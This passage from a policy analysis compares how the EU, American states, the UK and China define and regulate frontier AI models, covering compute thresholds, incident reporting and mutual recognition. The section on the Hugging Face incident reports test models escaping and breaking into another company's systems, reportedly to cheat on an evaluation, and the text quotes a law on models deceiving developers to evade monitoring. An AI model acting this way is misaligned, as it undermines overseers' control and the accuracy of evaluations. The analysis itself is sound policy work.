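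The argument is weaker for other kinds of model. A specialised hacking tool that a company sells to a few security firms may not influence public opinion or reach the public, so better test questions wouldn't bring it into the filing system. To cover it, the government would have to change the conditions in Articles 2 and 17. The same is true of a model that a laboratory keeps in-house. A check at release also does little about open weights once they are published, because nobody can recall them, as Hogue-Spears acknowledges.

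A lack of expertise is another limit. The CAC completed 133 filings in two months, which is feasible when reviewers check answers against a list of forbidden topics. Testing whether a model can plan a cyberattack takes skilled testers, special tools and much more time per model. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which covers both the American and Chinese bureaucracies, finds that bodies with formal authority are critically short of specialised capacity to evaluate frontier models. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China's system for evaluating frontier risks was behind that of the United States.

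The first reading describes the current law, and the second describes what the CAC could build from it. A foreign regulator can learn from a filing number that a service went through a Chinese security assessment centred on content, but not how much compute the developer used or whether anybody tested the model for the abilities that worry EU and Californian officials.

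## The same models under each definition

Applying all the definitions to the same models shows how much the definitions differ in practice. The European and Californian definitions depend on training compute, which most developers keep secret. But anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of its training data can estimate the compute roughly.

### Estimating training compute

The rule of thumb is the formula from the European guidelines, 6 × parameters × training tokens. When a language model processes a token, it performs roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more. *Scaling laws as governance clocks* gives the same formula in its account of a 2020 paper on scaling laws by Jared Kaplan and colleagues.

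Take a model with 400 billion parameters (4 × 10^11) and 15 trillion training tokens (1.5 × 10^13):

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 3.6 times the EU's threshold but just over a third of California's. The AI Act therefore presumes that the model poses systemic risk, while California doesn't count it as a frontier model. To exceed California's threshold, the developer would have to train a model of this size on about 42 trillion tokens.

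The formula can mislead outsiders because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, P is the number of active parameters. If the model above used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, its training compute would be 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold as well. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning and the generation of synthetic data, which can add substantially to the total.

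### Four constructed cases

The four models in this table are hypothetical general-purpose language models. All except the unreleased one power public chatbots in the EU, California, Britain and mainland China. Every developer except the small firm earns more than $500 million a year.

| Constructed model | EU | California | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, from a company with billions in revenue | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Not a frontier model | No legal duty; AISI may test it | Company must file the service |
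| 2 × 10^26 FLOP, from a firm earning $100 million | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Frontier model, but only the basic duties apply | No legal duty; AISI may test it | Company must file the service |
| 8 × 10^24 FLOP, distilled from a competitor's model and close to the frontier in ability | No presumption, but the Commission may designate it | Not a frontier model | No legal duty; AISI may test it | Company must file the service |
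| 2 × 10^26 FLOP, never released | Disputed | Frontier model; all duties apply except the report due at release | No legal duty; AISI needs the developer's consent | Nothing to file |

From January 2027, New York and Illinois will classify the models the same way as California, apart from their minor exceptions. The table has no column for the US federal government because nobody outside it knows what score the NSA requires.

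No two jurisdictions treat all four models alike. California imposes more duties on the firm earning $100 million than on the company earning billions, because only the smaller firm's model is above the compute threshold. Neither has to write a safety framework for its model, because the larger company's model used too little compute and the smaller firm has too little revenue. In the EU, both have the full set of duties. Training a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would cost about $208 million on Clark's early 2024 figures, which a firm with $100 million in revenue could plausibly fund if it had investors.

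The distilled model falls outside the American state laws even though it is nearly as capable as the best models. CSIS thinks New York was probably right to drop its rule on distillation, because developers may find other ways to make small models very capable. A bill in Michigan takes a broader approach and would cover models that cost more than $5 million in compute, if the developer had also spent more than $100 million on compute for its models over the previous year. At Clark's prices, and excluding failed runs, the distilled model would cost about $5.6 million, so the bill would cover it if its developer met the $100 million threshold. But the model's cost would drop below $5 million as chips got cheaper.

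The leading companies have models like the unreleased one of the four. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Anthropic published results for three models it had kept in-house. The newest scored 186.3 on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, while Anthropic's best public model scored 179.4.

### How many models each threshold covers

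In May 2026, CSIS counted models by training compute, using estimates from Epoch AI. Three were above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Around fifteen were between 10^25 and 10^26. By these estimates, the European presumption covers about six times as many models as the American state definitions.

Neither count is exact. Sexton's memo, which also relied on Epoch AI, gave at least 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025. The total can't have fallen to 18 since then, because a model's training compute doesn't shrink. CSIS counted notable models on the market, which may explain much of the difference. CSIS also wrongly treated SB 53's revenue test as a condition for covering a model at all, but this doesn't affect the count, since CSIS expected both xAI and OpenAI to pass that test.

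*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how these numbers will grow. It projects how much compute developers will have for training and divides it among models of different sizes. It estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26 (both 90 percent confidence intervals). Its median forecast is only 14 to 16 new models a year under a moving threshold that covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far.

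Epoch AI similarly projected that about ten notable models would be above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Its 80 percent intervals account for uncertainty about how much computation a dollar will buy, how long training runs will last, and how developers will divide their compute among models. Epoch AI warns that its projections probably undercount models once a threshold is well behind the frontier, because developers publish less about smaller models and fewer of them are notable enough for its database. It concludes that regulators will have to handle many models or raise their thresholds over time.

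Both forecasts assume that developers will keep increasing the compute they use for their models. In May 2026, CSIS counted three models, already well below the ten that Epoch AI had expected. Secrecy may account for some of the gap, but Anthropic has since suggested another explanation.

### Anthropic's disclosure

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Some of these models had advanced the frontier. Public estimates of the models' compute had typically been too high.

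Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that many of these models had used far less, 机器之心 reports. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the online forum LessWrong, relays McCandlish's clarification that the figures include reinforcement learning. That matters in California because a total for pretraining alone (the main run, in which a model learns to predict text) could have made models above the legal threshold appear to be below it.

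A Claude model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations isn't a frontier model under the state laws, however capable it is. Anthropic doesn't have to publish the basic report when it releases such a model, cover the model in its safety framework, or report an accident involving it. Anthropic can still be a large frontier developer because of another model above the threshold. If it had no such model and wasn't training one, it would have no duties under SB 53.

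The disclosure doesn't change CSIS's count of three, since none of those models is Anthropic's, but it does weaken the forecasts. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations on any single model, even if it put no limits on its own research. In that case, the number of models above 10^26 could grow as Kumar and Manning predict while some of the most capable models remain below it. Models a little below 10^26 are still well above the EU's threshold of 10^25. But "far less" has no lower limit, so some Claude models could be below the EU's threshold too.

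Anthropic hasn't said which models were below the threshold. "Most" allows for exceptions, and these could be its strongest models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that the statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable having used more than 10^26. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had guessed about 10^27 for Mythos based on Anthropic's overall supply of compute, and that could still be right. Nesov's estimate of 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 models now looks too high, and he has roughly halved his estimate of how many chips Anthropic used.

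His estimates also depend on the number format. Chips can do more operations per second when they store numbers less precisely, and on many older chips the 8-bit format is about twice as fast as the 16-bit one. A developer running the same chips for the same time might do 6 × 10^25 operations with 16-bit numbers and 1.2 × 10^26 with 8-bit numbers. Only the second model would be above California's threshold, since SB 53 counts operations regardless of their precision. An outsider who knows how many chips a company used, but not the format, can easily misjudge whether the model is above the threshold.

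### Why California's law didn't cover the Hugging Face incident

The limits of the state definitions became a political issue after two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The models were reportedly seeking information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI disclosed the incident itself. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

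None of these incidents triggered SB 53, and accounts of why differ. Constantin, citing Politico, reports that the Hugging Face incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, and that OpenAI wants the law to cover models still in training. That could mean the law didn't apply because OpenAI hadn't released the models. But *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident didn't meet the reporting threshold, which could refer to how serious the incident was or, less naturally, to the compute threshold.

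The law rules out the first explanation, because the duty to report incidents doesn't depend on a release. The lack of a release only explains why OpenAI hadn't published a basic report on the models.

If both models used less than 10^26 operations, they were below the law's compute threshold and nothing they did in the incident was reportable. Anthropic's disclosure makes this more plausible than it seemed in July, but outsiders can't check without OpenAI's figures.

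The definition of an incident is the best-supported explanation, because it would exclude the break-in even if both models were above the compute threshold. In SB 53, the California Legislature listed four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
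- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Nobody reported injuries from the break-in, or losses close to the $1 billion in the definition of catastrophic risk. The third item covers loss of control only if somebody was hurt, even though an escape from a test environment otherwise resembles it. Only the last item might fit, because a lawyer could argue that models which escape to cheat on an evaluation are deceiving their developer. But breaking through a security barrier isn't necessarily deception, and the state evidently didn't think the incident qualified.

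European rules set a lower threshold for reporting. CSIS notes that the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily use to show that they follow the AI Act, gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. This duty applies even if nobody is injured. Whether it applied to OpenAI's models depends on how far the Act covers a model before its release, which is unsettled.

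In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. It wants developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. One expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could also protect OpenAI's lead, because smaller competitors would find them harder to afford.

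According to Pho, Senator Wiener argued that Governor Newsom should have accepted the original bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it. His argument has merit on incident reporting, because SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours when a covered model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if the harm hadn't happened yet. The break-in might well have met that test. However, SB 1047 had the same compute threshold as SB 53, so neither Wiener's original bill nor OpenAI's request would help if the models fell below it.

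### Why compute and capability drift apart

The compute needed to reach a given level of ability is falling for several reasons, one of which is that algorithms and data are improving. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put models and benchmarks from different years on a single scale, so that even models that had never taken the same tests could be compared. It estimated that training became about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. The compute required would fall below California's threshold almost immediately and below the EU's after about 15 months.

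Other measurements show slower progress. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of published training methods and public datasets, one of each from every year from 2019 to 2025, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better training methods made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or a little less than a doubling each year. But their largest models used only 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of California's threshold, and they tested only methods that companies had made public. Leading developers may have made faster progress with methods they kept secret.

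Reinforcement learning has also changed how much capability developers get from their compute. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later model o3. The two were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but o3 scored 149 on the capability index and GPT-4o scored 127, a gap due largely to reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reports that GPT-4.5 was better than o3 at predicting text but scored only 137. The Epoch AI list that CSIS used puts GPT-4.5 above 10^26 FLOP but doesn't include o3. If that list is right about both models, California's threshold would cover GPT-4.5 but not the more capable o3. However, o3 may be missing only because outsiders couldn't estimate its compute.

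The state laws and the European guidelines count the compute used for reinforcement learning. Every operation counts equally toward a threshold, though one used for reinforcement learning may add more ability than one used for pretraining. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason before they answer.

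Distillation widens the gap further. If the larger model used to train the distilled model in the table took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the distilled model's total of 8 × 10^24 FLOP leaves out nearly all the compute that contributed to its capabilities.

None of the laws counts the computation that a model performs while people use it. Models such as o3 write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and they often do better on hard problems when they reason for longer. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. The 400-billion-parameter model from the first example needs about 8 × 10^14 FLOP to write 1,000 tokens, and a hundred times as much to write 100,000. A user who pays for the longer answer may get help with a task that the model couldn't do otherwise, but the model's training compute, and therefore its legal status, stays the same.

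### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds never thought of them as precise. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to update the thresholds as the technology changed and to add other measures as part of the review. Compute is also still a practical measure, since a developer can estimate it before training and officials can check it against a chip supplier's records.

Other measures have weaknesses that compute doesn't. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories pace their work by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. A lower loss usually means a better model. Kaplan values loss as a research tool but argues against relying on it for limits, because it doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. Developers could also make the loss look worse with almost no downside,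 for instance by changing settings late in training, since customers don't pay for a low loss. According to 机器之心, the evaluation group METR found that OpenAI's loss had fallen four to ten times faster since early 2026, without a matching acceleration in its capability scores.

Kaplan also considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Companies need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, even when no single model uses 10^26 operations. Total computing capacity may therefore still indicate which companies could reach the frontier, even after the compute used for individual models has become a poor guide.

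But a first filter is useful only if it catches nearly everything that needs a closer look. Catching some weak models does limited harm, because a regulator can examine and release them, but it may never look at a strong model that the filter missed. By this standard, 10^26 is too high if the developer of some of the most capable models can stay below it. This is one reason Anthropic has, since June 2026, asked for a threshold of 10^25. A lower threshold would cover many more models, perhaps 300 by the end of 2028 on Kumar and Manning's upper estimate, and create more work for companies and officials.

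The filter argument supports the European law better than the laws of California, New York and Illinois. All four use the filter, but only the EU adds a second stage, in which providers can rebut a model's classification and the Commission can designate other models.

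## Where the differences obstruct cooperation and where they do not

Two laws can cover different models and still impose the same duties on developers. CSIS compared nine sets of rules and proposals and found that they differ on which models to govern but share the main duties, such as publishing a safety framework and reducing risks. All but one also call for developers to protect their models against theft.

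The choice of rules makes the agreement look broader than it is. Six of the nine are bills from American states, whose legislators learned from one another, and one of them, SB 1047, never became law. The other three are the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments and a proposal from Anthropic, which leaves out China's filing rules.

In *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*, Fine, a lawyer, comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. Fine finds few similarities between California's law and the EU's beyond the fact that both govern AI. Fine's comparison covers the whole AI Act, including its rules for high-risk systems and for businesses that merely use AI, while CSIS looks only at the rules for the most capable models. CSIS's comparison is more useful for a frontier developer.

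The shared duties still differ in strength. The Code requires independent outside evaluators to test a model, unless the model is similar to one already found safe enough or the company can't find anyone qualified. SB 53 only requires a large developer to disclose how far it involved outside evaluators. Under the Code, a company must also decide before release whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and add safeguards and reassess if it isn't. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, but sets no limit on the risk the developer may accept under it.

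### Catastrophic risk and systemic risk

The laws differ more over which harms count. The American state laws set the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, while the EU's "systemic risk" has no such numbers. The definition that accompanies the EU's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* requires the risk to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the products built on a model. The impact can come from harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

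Suppose a political group uses a model to hold private conversations with two million voters and mislead them about an election. Nobody is hurt and no property is lost, so this isn't a catastrophic risk in California, but it could well be a systemic risk in the EU. Or suppose a model's false reports cause a panic that reduces the value of shares by $50 billion. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) doesn't count lost equity value as property damage, while European rules list economic security among the things a developer should consider.

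That list is in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, narrows systemic risk to four dangers that every signatory must examine:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
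- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The first three risks overlap closely with California's definition, and only manipulation has no counterpart there, so the practical gap is much smaller than it appears from the legal definitions. But signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond these four, and the Code's examples include major accidents, damage to democratic processes and "non-human welfare".

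Adopting the same compute threshold would not remove these differences. If California lowered its threshold to 10^25 operations, as AB 1 proposes, a model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations would be covered in both California and the EU. The developer could use one set of hacking tests for both, but only the EU would require an assessment of how well the model manipulates people, unless California also changed its definition of catastrophic risk.

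The same biology test might even lead to different conclusions under California's law and the Code. California's law excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. The Code's description of the danger has no such exclusion, and its criterion is whether a model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors. If a model explains a step that is already in a textbook, a developer could argue that the explanation doesn't count under California's law, but under the Code it would have to consider how much the explanation helped.

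### One break-in, two regulators

In a hypothetical case, a company with billions in revenue trains a model with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A criminal uses the model to break into the network of a firm that runs hospitals in Spain and California, then copies patient records. Nobody is hurt. The developer learns of its model's role on 1 March.

The AI Act requires the developer to report a serious incident to the Commission and, where appropriate, national authorities "without undue delay". The Code sets the deadlines. This incident is probably a serious cybersecurity breach, which the developer must report to the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved, so by 6 March. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model's part in them and the developer's response. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report with a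 root cause analysis no later than 60 days after resolving the incident.

In California the developer has no duty to report, because the model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Under SB 53, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents with smaller models. Training the model with more compute wouldn't change the result in this case, as the first row of the table shows.

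| What happened | EU deadline under the Code | California, 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | California, 2 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal uses the model to copy hospital records; nobody is hurt | 5 days | No duty | No duty |
| The same attack seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure | 2 days | No duty | No duty |
| The developer loses control of the model, and one patient dies | 10 days | No duty | 15 days |
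| A criminal follows the model's advice and kills one person | 10 days | No duty | No duty |

California's definition covers only cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, so the second row holds even for $2 billion in damage if the criminal closely supervised the attack. In the EU, one death is enough for a report, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) explains, and the model's part in it can be indirect. The compute threshold determines the outcome only in the third row. In the other three, the definition of an incident would exclude the case from California's system whatever the threshold was.

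By 6 March, the AI Office knows which model was involved and roughly what happened. California's Office of Emergency Services may know nothing, though some of the patients live in the state. It could learn of the incident from the developer, the hospitals or the press. An employee is a less likely source, because SB 53 protects safety staff at frontier developers who report catastrophic dangers from foundation models of any size, but not those who report lesser dangers.

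The AI Office can't simply forward the report. Article 78 of the European Union's AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries if they have a confidentiality arrangement with it. A Californian agency might not count as such a regulator, since California isn't a country.

Sending information from California to the AI Office is no easier. If an incident with a larger model did have to be reported in California, state officials could pass the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The statute doesn't mention foreign regulators, and it exempts the reports from public records requests. From January 2027 the state will publish anonymised, aggregated figures on incidents each year, but the AI Office couldn't tell from them which model to investigate.

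With identical definitions, both regulators would therefore receive a report about the same incident, but they would still need a confidentiality agreement to discuss it. They could reach that agreement without changing any definition. In the meantime, a developer can voluntarily send its European report to California.

A common reporting format would also help. The OECD has one for AI incidents, and the Commission wants its own incident monitoring to match it where possible. But the law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission's draft guidance on this applies only to high-risk systems. The Commission has a separate template, based on the Code, for the most capable models, according to Digital Policy Alert's database entry *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

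### What divergence costs

Fritz and Giardini, who run that database, argue that different rules are expensive. They compared 11 comprehensive AI rulebooks paragraph by paragraph and sorted their contents into 70 kinds of requirement. The rulebooks differed even where governments had endorsed the same principles. More than 30 percent of China's requirements concerned fairness, compared with 15 percent of the EU's. More than 40 percent of the EU's requirements concerned accountability.

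They argue that companies will leave some markets because they can't afford to follow every set of rules, and that small firms will suffer most. After an incident, a company may also be notifying different authorities when it should be limiting the damage. As evidence that the market is already splitting, they mention that Meta delayed AI tools in the EU, that OpenAI left China in 2024, and that Apple removed generative AI apps from its Chinese store and kept its own AI out of Europe.

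These examples show that regulation can affect where companies offer AI, but none shows that differing definitions of frontier models caused those decisions. Fritz and Giardini themselves attribute Apple's decision in Europe to antitrust rules. Such decisions also aren't always permanent, since Apple's own AI service was on file with the Chinese regulator by November 2026. The count of 70 requirements shows how much the rules differ but doesn't measure the cost of those differences.

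The best available figures come from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which puts delayed or withheld releases at 11 percent in the EU and 7 percent in Britain. Because Britain has no frontier AI law, the difference of four percentage points is a better indication of the effect of European regulation than the full 11 percent. That difference also includes the effects of privacy, competition and copyright law, so the definition of a frontier model probably has only a small effect.

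A Völkerrechtsblog article also raises the risk of regulatory arbitrage, in which companies base themselves in permissive countries and reach stricter markets through intermediaries. It gives no measurements of this, and the EU's rules on indirect sales make this route difficult. Arbitrage is easier where a law's application depends on a company's choices during training. A developer can stop training at 9 × 10^25 operations and avoid California's duties for that model. This option doesn't depend on differences between countries' laws, because the developer would still have it if California had the world's only frontier law.

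Once a developer has added up a model's compute, working out its legal status takes little work, but testing it takes far more. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, so a second regulator that insisted on separate tests after the first had finished could delay a release by another four weeks. This could happen even if both regulators used the same definition, because the delay would come from the refusal to accept existing tests.

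### Following the strictest rule everywhere

One reply to the cost argument is that only a few very large companies build frontier models, and that they can afford lawyers in both the EU and California and can follow the strictest rule in every market. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet its obligations.

Their published frameworks support the reply. CSIS cites a 2025 University of Oxford report that compared several companies' frameworks with the Code and found a great deal of alignment. The laws also make documents fairly easy to reuse. California lets developers include their release report in a larger document, such as the "system card" that many companies already publish with a new model. It also requires large developers to explain how they incorporate international standards into their frameworks.

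Most of the leading American developers have also accepted the European version. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter and must show by other means that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright duties.

The strictest version of the rule is partly optional, and several of the most important companies, including Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, haven't signed up to it. Companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act, but they have to demonstrate compliance by other means. After the hospital break-in, Meta would have to report without undue delay, but not within an agreed number of days.

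A published framework also doesn't prove that a company follows it. CSIS cites a 2025 index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, in which only three of seven firms reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, gave its top-rated company 34 percent. These results are more than a year old, but they suggest that it is easier to make the documents agree than to get companies to follow them.

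The reply will also be weaker if more companies are covered. The Code's drafters warned that the 10^25 threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise it, add other criteria or make the presumption easier to contest. A provider with 60 employees can't run a separate compliance team for each market, as Google can. The Code lets small companies comply in simpler ways, but that helps them only in the EU.

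Some rules can't be ranked from lenient to strict. A company that applied China's tests for political content worldwide would make its product worse for users elsewhere. It can instead offer a separate version for China, at some expense.

Even where a developer can comply with every jurisdiction's rules by following the strictest one, regulators do not automatically learn what it has reported elsewhere. Meeting every European deadline for reporting the hospital break-in, for example, does not inform California of it.

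### Why the definitions differ

Sarosh Nagar argues in Foreign Policy's *Governments Can't Agree on What AI Actually Is* (2026) that governments lack shared concepts. Some people use "AI" to mean chatbots, others ordinary machine learning, and others machines far more intelligent than humans. Nagar borrows a comparison from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who liken this to having only the word "vehicle" for every form of transport. Before ChatGPT was released, the Carnegie Endowment (2022) similarly warned that small differences in definition could have major effects on policy.

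Nagar considers a second disagreement, over how much AI will change and how soon, more important. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to have a modest effect over decades, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects it to transform nearly everything very soon. A government that agrees with Acemoglu has little reason to regulate models for dangers it doesn't expect.

The rival explanation is that governments define frontier AI differently because they want different things. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) describes regulation as a competition in which governments use rules to promote national interests and companies try to shape those rules in their favour. A strict government risks losing business to a lenient one, but if each country insists on its own rules, the market breaks up. Lancieri expects countries with similar interests to form clubs and harmonize their laws,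 but also expects high stakes and conflicting interests to push countries towards isolation.

CSIS offers a third account, in which the laws evolved together. It doubts that the EU simply exported its rules, because President Biden's executive order came first and gave European negotiators and American states a reference point. After that, many of the same people worked on both sides of the Atlantic. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and later chaired a working group for the European Code. Rishi Bommasani helped write California's report on frontier AI and was a vice-chair of another working group for the Code. The same few companies lobbied in both places.

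This history explains why the duties are so similar, and it counts against Nagar's first explanation. Rule drafters in Brussels and Sacramento know what their counterparts mean by a general-purpose model. The EU and California describe such models in nearly the same words and measure their training in the same unit, but they chose thresholds that differ tenfold because they had different aims.

Political interests explain the American changes better than new understanding does. New York's switch to California's definitions and California's higher revenue test both came from political bargaining, and neither required anyone to learn a new concept.

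Nagar's second explanation is harder to dismiss, because beliefs about AI affect what governments think is in their interest. When Anthropic's Mythos model led the US administration to reconsider its opposition to new rules, the administration still wanted American companies to stay ahead, but it had changed its mind about the danger of AI.

China's example suggests that missing concepts are not the main obstacle to cooperation. China took little part in the process CSIS describes, yet Chinese officials, like Western ones, warn in their latest safety framework of models that escape human control. GCSP also sees the major powers beginning to agree on the most catastrophic risks. But the main purpose of China's binding rules has been to control content, and Chinese officials could adopt every term in the European Code without changing that.

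## Mutual recognition: accepting another country's tests and audits

Two governments that define frontier models differently can still spare a developer from testing the same model twice if one accepts the tests and audits that the other requires. Governments already do this for aircraft, medicines and personal data. No frontier AI law yet recognizes a foreign government's assessment, but several contain provisions that lawmakers could extend to do so.

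### Three kinds of recognition

Governments can recognize foreign testing bodies, foreign rules, or a company's compliance with another law.

In the bicycle-helmet example, the importing country might keep its own crash test but let a laboratory in the exporting country carry it out. The exporting government checks that the laboratory is competent and nominates it, and the importing government adds it to a list of accepted laboratories. The importing country has to trust the laboratory's work, but it doesn't have to trust the exporting country's laws.

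Equivalence takes more trust, because the importing country relies on the foreign rules themselves and on how well foreign officials enforce them.

A legislature can also write a compliance clause, under which a company that follows another law counts as having followed this one. An agency usually decides which other laws qualify, and each company chooses whether to comply through one of them.

| | What the country accepts | Who decides | How it ends |
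|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition of testing bodies | A foreign laboratory's tests against the country's own rules | Both governments, under an agreement | The importing government removes the laboratory from its list, or the agreement ends |
| Equivalence | Compliance with foreign rules | An authority in the importing country | The authority withdraws its decision, the decision expires, or a court annuls it |
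| Compliance clause | Compliance with another law that an agency has designated | The legislature, the agency and the company | The agency revokes the designation, or the company opts out |

### Compliance clauses in the American state laws

The compliance clauses in California, New York and Illinois cover only federal rules. California's SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are at least substantially equivalent to California's and whose purpose is to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. Once a developer declares to the office that it wants to use the federal rule, following that rule counts as following California's reporting rules, and breaking it counts as breaking California law.

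Opting in could therefore leave a developer with a shorter deadline. If a designated federal rule required reports within 48 hours, a developer that had opted in and reported after 60 hours would violate California law, even though the state's own deadline is 15 days.

The New York State Senate's text has nearly the same clause, but it requires developers to send the state a copy of each federal report when they submit it. The Illinois General Assembly wrote a much broader clause that can replace the whole act.

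| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a federal rule can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The whole act |
| Must the state designate a rule? | No, it may | No, it may | Yes, if one meets the conditions |
| Must the federal rule require equivalent audits? | No | No | Yes |
| Does the state get copies of federal reports? | Not necessarily | Yes | Not necessarily |
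| If the federal rule no longer qualifies | The state must revoke the designation | The state must revoke the designation | The state must update its guidance |

Congress hasn't passed a law that would qualify, but guidance documents can also qualify under the clauses, so the administration could issue one without Congress. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's guide, suggests that a federal framework covering audits, incident reports and risk assessments could meet the Illinois conditions.

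A state legislature could extend its clause to foreign rules by changing "federal" to "federal or foreign". The European rules wouldn't automatically qualify. The Code of Practice allows ten days to report a fatal loss of control, compared with 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The state laws also require a report when a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. The EU might not count such deception as a serious incident unless the model also breached somebody's security.

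New York's requirement for copies would be worth keeping in any international version, because the developer doesn't have to meet two standards and both governments still learn what happened. California's clause could leave the state without the reports. New York can also pass incident reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. The text doesn't limit these to American entities, so the state could arguably share a report with the EU's AI Office, which California's law doesn't provide for.

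### What the AI Act allows

*Article 39* of the EU's AI Act allows assessment bodies in a country that has an agreement with the EU to do the work of "notified bodies", the organisations that EU governments appoint to check certain products. The foreign bodies must meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. Under *Recital 127*, the European Commission should pursue mutual recognition agreements with other countries for this purpose.

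Article 39 belongs to the chapter on high-risk AI systems, such as some facial-recognition systems, and doesn't cover general-purpose models. The definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 39* limits "conformity assessment" to showing that a high-risk system meets the requirements in that chapter. A laboratory in California could therefore gain the right to assess a facial-recognition system for the European market, but not a frontier model.

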